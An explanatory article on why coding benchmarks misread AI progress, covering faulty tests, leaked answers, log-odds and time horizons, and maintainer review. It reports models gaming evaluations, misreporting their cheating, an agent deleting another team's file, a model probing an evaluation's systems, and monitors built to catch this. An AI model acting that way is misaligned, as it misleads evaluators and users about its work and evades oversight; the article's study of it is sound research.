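# Why coding benchmarks can mislead about AI progress, and how to judge models by their trend

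## What a coding benchmark measures

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, with a fixed way of scoring, that researchers and companies use to compare AI models that write software. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes (the pass rate) is the model's score. AI developers publish these scores when they release a model. Buyers use them to choose between models, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the field is moving.

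The best-known example, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and leaked answers. It is still a good benchmark to learn from because anyone can look up its tasks and their human-written solutions.

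### One task from start to finish

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. The benchmark task django__django-11099 began as an ordinary bug report, Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks each new username against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse named the two validators that needed the change and suggested a new pattern for both.

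Django's developers fixed the bug by changing the pattern on two lines of one file from `^[\w.@+-]+$` to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. On GitHub, which hosts the code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The merged human change is the task's reference solution, or golden patch.

The benchmark turns this history into a test for AI by restoring the code to its state just before the fix. A model gets the bug report and the whole codebase, but not the fix or the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

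A language model only produces text, so it needs software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This software, called the scaffold, also gives the model tools, instructions and a budget. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark, describes a scaffold that is little more than a loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output, and takes the next. The model has a command line and two tools for editing files, and is instructed not to change the existing tests. It has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history because it contains the human solution. To fix the username bug, an agent might search for the validators by name, open the file, edit the two patterns, test a username that ends with a line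 break, and stop.

The automated grader then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after it, so they check that the edit has broken nothing else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later version, shows what a check for this bug looks like. It tests each validator on a list of names it must reject, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The new pattern rejects that name, which the old one accepted.

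An agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both groups, and nobody reads the code itself. An agent that copied Grosse's suggested pattern should pass, since that pattern behaves the same way as the merged one. An agent that repaired only the first validator would score zero, the same as one that did nothing.

### What the 500 tasks are

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests in twelve Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and threw out every case in which no test went from fail to pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

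Some of the tasks were close to impossible, however skilled the agent was. In one, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tasks had been lowering them.

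The username bug is fairly typical of what is left. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are reorganisations of existing code. Django alone supplies nearly half, and the five largest projects supply more than 80%. The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each:

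| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | three tasks | |

The selection method explains much of this. A pull request that closes one clearly described issue and comes with its own test is usually small, and human screeners removed vaguer requests that an engineer might have clarified by asking a colleague.

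A score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on an easier 300-task version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain measured 33% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench also publish a comparison in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark for coding agents, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The top models on a leaderboard are often separated by less than that.

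### One score, three questions

People use a score like 80.9% to answer three different questions: what a model can do on the benchmark's tasks, how useful it is at work, and how fast models are improving.

A benchmark score comes closest to measuring how well a model does the benchmark's own tasks with a particular scaffold. Treating it as a measure of usefulness requires two more assumptions, that the tasks resemble real work and that code which passes the tests is code somebody would want. Both are shaky. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of thin tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. So a score can overstate usefulness. Still, Brand and Denain argue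 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves, which is work people get paid for.

The same score can also understate how fast models are improving. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI described this as progress slowing down after the initial leaps. But a score cannot go above 100%, and in practice the limit is lower because some tasks have faulty tests. Once the best models solve nearly all the solvable tasks, the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Models can then keep improving at the same rate while their scores barely change.

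### Why percentage points are not equal steps

A simple formula makes this precise. Suppose that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, both on one scale, and that the chance p of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. As ability exceeds difficulty by more, p rises towards 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly. Plotting p against ability gives an S-shaped curve. Exam designers have long used this formula, the logistic relation, to place students and questions on a common scale, an approach called item response theory.

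Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply it to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adding one number per benchmark for how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. They reason that a score rises roughly in line with ability in the middle of the range and flattens at both ends, where a benchmark is too hard or too easy to tell models apart. They admit that no single number really captures what a model can do, and chose the simplest version to see whether it would work.

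Turned around, the relation reads:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. If the difficulty is fixed, a given gain in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the number of percentage points it adds depends on the model's starting pass rate.

Take the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. At 74.9% the odds are 74.9 to 25.1, or 2.98, and the log-odds are 1.09. At 80.9% the odds are 4.24 and the log-odds 1.44. The shift is 0.35. The same shift looks quite different from other starting points:

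| Score before | Score after a shift of 0.35 | Points gained | Extra tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 58.7% | 8.7 | 43 |
| 74.9% | 80.9% | 6.0 | 30 |
| 95% | 96.4% | 1.4 | 7 |

An improvement in log-odds that would look large at a score of 50% adds only seven solved tasks at 95%, few enough for a change of scaffold or computing set-up to outweigh it. Rises from 74.9% to 80.9% and from 90% to 96% are both six points, but the second takes a shift of 0.98 in log-odds, nearly three times as much as the first.

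A ceiling below 100% makes the distortion worse. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. If 10% were invalid and no model could pass them, the best models went from solving 83.2% of the solvable tasks to 89.9%, and the shift is 0.58 instead of 0.35. A reader who sees only the six-point gain can't tell which shift is correct.

This calculation doesn't prove that models were improving quickly in those six months, because it measures the size of a shift but not its cause. A better scaffold or memorized answers also raise the log-odds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, recited the fix for the username bug when OpenAI gave it only the task's label. Comparing shifts across two benchmarks also assumes that their tasks are about equally spread in difficulty. Still, log-odds, or a similar measure, are a better starting point than points for comparing gains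 at different levels.

### From difficulty to time

Log-odds mean nothing to most people. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's ability at about 2.6 on their scale, and they concede that this number is not very informative by itself. One remedy is to measure a task's difficulty by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

The measure has to be the logarithm of the time, so that every doubling counts as an equal step, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides decent evidence for this choice. It estimated the difficulty of tasks purely from which models passed and failed them, and only then compared those estimates with human times. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26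 times as much human time.

With this substitution the logistic relation becomes a success curve, which gives one model's chance of success on tasks of every length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the method, write it as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model's time horizon is a point on this curve: the human time of tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. Take a model with h equal to one hour and, for simplicity, β equal to 1 with natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is therefore one hour and its 80%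 time horizon 15 minutes. The hour is a length of human work. It does not mean that the model runs for an hour.

Unlike a pass rate, a time horizon has no upper limit, although measuring a long one requires long tasks and people to time on them. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor represents the same gain in ability only if task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and it rises unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

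## Flawed tests, leaked answers and cheating

Pass rates, log-odds and time horizons are all calculated from attempts that an automated grader has marked as pass or fail. If the marks are wrong, changing the scale won't correct them. A capable model can fail a task because the tests are faulty, and a weaker one can pass by reproducing an answer from its training data or by finding a way around the task. These errors shift the level of scores and can also change their slope, meaning how fast they rise from one model to the next. The slope is harder to correct because the size of the error may change between models.

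### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best models still failed about a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

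The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In the task pylint-dev__pylint-4551, for example, the model has to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that the diagrams include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. If a model solves the problem with a function of a different name, the tests stop with an import error before they check whether its solution works.

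In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, the task sympy__sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one function of a mathematics library, but the description covers only one of them. OpenAI often saw models fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. Flaws like this are hard to avoid when a benchmark reuses tests from real projects, because developers write those tests to check their own change and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

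The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. Faulty tests cause failures, so flawed tasks are naturally more common in this sample than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but it is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass tasks with such tests, so few of those tasks would have entered the sample.

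The 82 flawed tasks also affect the slope. If no model could pass any of them, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a shift of 1.25 in log-odds, about twice the 0.58 we get by assuming that 10% of tasks are impossible. The apparent slowdown would then be a big improvement. But models do pass some of the flawed tasks, and how they pass them matters a lot.

### The same trouble in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks from both public and private codebases. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

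An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had picked out, so neither count includes any flawed tasks among the other 445.

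Most of the flaws fell into four types:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it differs in detail from the developers' version | Down |
| Underspecified description | The tests enforce a requirement that a model could not reasonably infer | Down |
| Misleading description | The description points towards behaviour that the tests reject | Down |
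| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Up |

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent pipeline did so in only 4.1%. That may be because missing tests, unlike strict ones, don't produce a visible failure to investigate. Even thorough tests can pass code that a reviewer would send back.

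It's tempting to think that flaws pushing in opposite directions cancel out. They may do so for the level of one model's score, but they don't for the slope. Let u be the share of tasks that every model passes because the tests are too lenient, and d the share that every model fails because the task is unfair. If a model passes a share p of the remaining, sound tasks, its score is

score = u + (1 − u − d) × p

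With u at 10% and d at 20%, a model that solves 40% of the sound tasks scores 38%, which is nearly right. A later model that solves 80% of them scores 66%. The measured gain is 28 points instead of 40, because neither kind of flawed task leaves any room for improvement. Real flaws are less absolute, since even a lenient test rejects some solutions and a model sometimes passes a strict one by luck, but they still make progress look smaller than it is.

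### What an 80.3% score can mean

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. That score means 587 passes. By the agent pipeline's count, only 531 tasks are sound, so even if the model solved all of them, it also passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, which raises the minimum to 105.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. They are the main flaw in about 30 tasks by the pipeline's count and about 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 26 passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, were on tasks whose flaws should have made it fail. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement from nearby code, as a good engineer might, or it may have already known the answer or cheated. OpenAI's published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

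The same arithmetic puts limits on how well the models did on the sound tasks. At one extreme, the model passed every broken task, and at the other it passed as few of them as the total allows:

| Count of broken tasks | Pass rate on sound tasks when the score was 23.3% | Pass rate on sound tasks when the score was 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agent pipeline) | 0% to 32% | 73% to 100% |
| 249 (engineers) | 0% to 35% | 70% to 100% |

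So 80.3% is a poor guide to the model's ability, because it fits both a model that solves every sound task and one that fails three in ten. The rise in scores is much more reliable. Even in the worst case, where the earlier model's passes were all on sound tasks and the later model passed every broken one, the pass rate on sound tasks rose from 35% to 70%. Flaws in the 249 tasks can't explain that increase. Leaked answers and cheating could explain part of it, because they produce passes on sound tasks too.

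### How OpenAI showed that answers had leaked

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train language models on public code and discussions, so contamination is likely. The first evidence that it had happened came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

One of them was django__django-14725, where the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and the model had evidently learned this from the release notes or something like them. An engineer who follows Django closely might have known it too, but knowing what the developers later did is little evidence of skill at fixing the bug.

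OpenAI then looked for leaks across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 then questioned three other models over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. From a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed, and quoted a code comment word for word. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some descriptions or solutions.

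This is strong evidence that contamination exists, but only weak evidence of how much there is. OpenAI didn't report how many leaked tasks each model had seen, so nobody can subtract them from its score. A persistent questioner that knows the answer may also get a model to reproduce memorized material that it would never produce in an ordinary attempt.

Remembering a fix doesn't always help a model. The report for the username bug already contains the new pattern, so a model that remembers the fix gains almost nothing over one that reads the report. With `edit_only`, however, remembering is almost the only way to pass. Leaked answers should therefore help most on tasks that are unfair to begin with. OpenAI found signs of this, reporting that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to succeed because they knew what the tests required. Contamination thus offsets part of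 the damage from flawed tests, but only for models that have seen the answers.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have passed some of these tasks too, so the rise can't simply be attributed to them. Still, a model could gain this much by recalling memorized answers.

### A jump, then a false plateau

Contamination can make progress look too fast at one time and too slow at another. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the tasks and passes all of those, and that it passes a share p of the rest by its own ability. Its score is m + (1 − m) × p. Here are four invented generations of a model:

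| Generation | Memorized tasks (m) | Pass rate on the rest (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 76% |

Between generations 1 and 2, the benchmark leaked into the training data, and the score rose by 20 points without any gain in ability. Generation 3 was 10 points better than generation 2 on the tasks it had to work out, but its overall score rose by only 6 points because a model can't improve on tasks it already passes from memory. The developer removed the benchmark from the training data before generation 4, and the score stayed the same even though ability rose by another 10 points.

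Ability was flat at first and then rose steadily, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that progress had been fast and then stopped. OpenAI explains the plateau on SWE-bench Verified similarly. It believes that rising scores had come to reflect exposure to the benchmark more than real skill, and that many of the remaining failures came from bad tests.

The obvious way to check for memorization is to run the same models on tasks that can't have been in their training data. When OpenAI probed SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution. Memorization is therefore less likely to explain most of the rise to 80.3%, although there has been more time for the public tasks to enter the training data of later models.

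To limit leaks, OpenAI advises benchmark builders to password-protect their tasks, and model developers to filter their training data strictly for canary strings, which are unusual marker texts that identify a benchmark's files. Keeping the tasks entirely private is safer still, but then outsiders can't check for flawed tests like the one that requires `get_annotation`.

### What counts as cheating, and how evaluators find it

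Cheating happens during the attempt. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. For example, an agent might look up a published solution or obtain the expected answers. The label does not imply that the model means to deceive anyone. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. If an unintended solution earns a high reward, training can steer the model towards it.

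Cheating can raise scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript, the full record of what an agent did. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average to 26.1%, and cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times. An earlier study had found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. Dreadnode's tasks told agents to break into systems, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary programming.

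An evaluator can check for cheating mechanically, by running extra tests the agent couldn't access or by seeing whether it edited the test files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared both methods with an AI judge on programming problems, in a setting where cheating was easy, and used human review to see which was right. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

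Unclear cases are harder to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. It proposes planting recognizable shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method reliably detects the use of planted shortcuts, but it may miss an agent that finds a different one.

AISI looks for cheating with an AI monitor that reads all of an agent's reasoning and actions. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified. They still treat the number of cases it finds as a minimum, and they read transcripts themselves before publishing any result about a model's capabilities.

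Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often did not discuss the cheating either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), by contrast, found an explicit justification in 72% of cheating episodes. The two studies used different tasks, and one of AISI's models often wrote no reasoning before the action in question. Even at 72%, a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss more than a quarter of the cases.

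### One model, three time horizons

When evaluators find that a model cheated, they have to decide how to score the attempt. They can mark it as a failure, which assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, or as a success, which assumes that it could have. They can also discard the attempt, but this skews the results if models cheat more on some tasks than on others.

For most models this choice had made a manageable difference. Then, in June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on the marking:

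| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The spread is so wide because only very long tasks can show where a strong model's success rate falls to half, and METR has few of them. Of its 228 tasks, only 5 take people 16 hours or more, according to *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's reference page on these measurements. Rescoring a few long tasks can therefore move the whole curve, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones. METR had already reported cheating on long tasks in May, when it judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert.

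This is a serious problem for anyone following the trend. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Metavert reports that METR estimates the recent doubling time at about 129 days. At that pace, the choice of marking rule can shift the result by about 19 months of progress.

METR's usual rule treats every model alike, but the more a model cheats, the more the rule lowers its score. A change in cheating between generations therefore looks like a change in ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. It would be a mistake to read that as four months without progress, or to read 270 hours as a huge jump in ability.

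METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible judgement about risk, but the model can't count as new evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to assess it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

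### How much cheating differs between models

If all models cheated equally often, comparisons between them would suffer less. They don't. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

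| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences near the top are too small to mean much, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Models from the same developer also differ widely, as Google's do here, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how far to trust a score.

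Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than faking a pass on a coding benchmark, so these rates don't measure the share of fake passes. Its definition includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

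Models can rank differently for cheating when the tasks change. AISI ran five models 475 times each on its cybersecurity tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, even though METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol to be the worst offender on METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

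Circumstances also change how often the same model cheats. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating, and in four cases a warning increased cheating. Other agents can influence a model even more strongly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

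A change in how often models cheat can therefore produce a false plateau or a false jump in scores, much as contamination can. In Kouremetis's averages, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. If the next generation solved 41.5% without cheating, the published score would not change, and it would hide a gain of about 15 points. If a later generation went back to cheating, its score could rise with no gain in ability.

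Harder benchmarks may lead to more cheating. Thaman found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, and suggests that training against cheating works only while the model can find an honest solution. In an extreme case, AISI mistakenly set up a task that was impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation's own systems that it set off a security alert. Flawed tasks may therefore prompt cheating as well as reward it. Evaluators usually replace saturated benchmarks with harder and longer tasks, which are the most prone to this problem.

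Better-built tests can greatly reduce cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should be secure by design, and gives benchmark builders a checklist of eight recurring weaknesses drawn from past incidents. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks the models completed.

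## Code that passes the tests but fails human review

Even when a model honestly passes fair tests, its code may not be good enough to use. In most projects, a maintainer responsible for the code reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. Tests only check what the code does when it runs, while the maintainer also has to consider whether people will be able to understand and change it later.

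### What a maintainer looks for

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to turn their standards into a benchmark. A change has to solve the problem and break nothing else. It should also pass the project's formatting checks, include tests that would catch the bug, leave unrelated code alone, and be readable and consistent with the rest of the project. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed one.

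One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, is to write a function named `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the error stream, the channel programs use for error messages. The model must then use it for every warning in the codebase. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. This produces the correct output, so a test of the output doesn't detect the problem. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will still go to the error stream. The benchmark counts this as a blocker.

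Code that passes the tests but fails human review can often be good enough for a small project. Large, mature projects with hundreds of contributors tend to have the strictest standards, and many benchmark tasks come from them.

### A first attempt to measure the gap

In August 2025, METR compared tests with human judgement on the 18 tasks mentioned earlier, which came from its trial of AI's effect on developers' speed. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

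Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work correctly. This sample is tiny, and even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, a random four would include no mergeable ones about one time in 16.

The rejected code was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing changes mergeable. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks, so about a third of the work remained. These times are rough guesses by people who do not maintain the projects.

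### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three software projects. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR took the changes from Epoch AI's runs of five models.

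The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before the fix. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, much as they would in ordinary work. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. It made the review more lenient than usual by removing leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests matters because all four changes that passed the automated tests in the 2025 study would have failed review for inadequate tests alone.

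In the main analysis, a change counted as accepted only if it passed the automated grader and the maintainer approved it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. Correct code sometimes fails tests, so METR also had maintainers review failed changes for 27 tasks. They found a valid change for only one of the tasks, and correcting for this made little difference to the results.

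### Allowing for noisy reviews

Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough. To measure this, METR included 47 reference solutions that the projects had already merged, without identifying them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human code:

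adjusted acceptance rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its changes pass the tests, and maintainers accept 34. The raw gap is 26 points. But these maintainers would accept only about 68 of 100 reference solutions, which are changes the projects had already merged. Dividing 34 by 68 gives the model an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The reference solutions all pass the tests, so the test score stays at 60% and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

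This calculation assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the changes that are as good as the merged human ones, and none of the worse ones. The adjusted rate is too high if they let some worse changes through, and too low if they recognized some of the reference solutions and were easier on them.

Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 2.7. A gap nine times the standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment, though these averages imply that the rejected share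 is slightly above 40%.

The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 reference solutions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, but there is clearly a gap. METR got very similar results when it counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable, so fussiness over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

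### Why they rejected the code

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason. The code might fail to solve the problem, break something else, or be of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. The table also shows METR's estimates of each model's 50% time horizon, first with the tests as the standard and then with the maintainers' decisions:

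| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Most changes failed the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more accepted, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Few more accepted, but many failures were now only about code quality |
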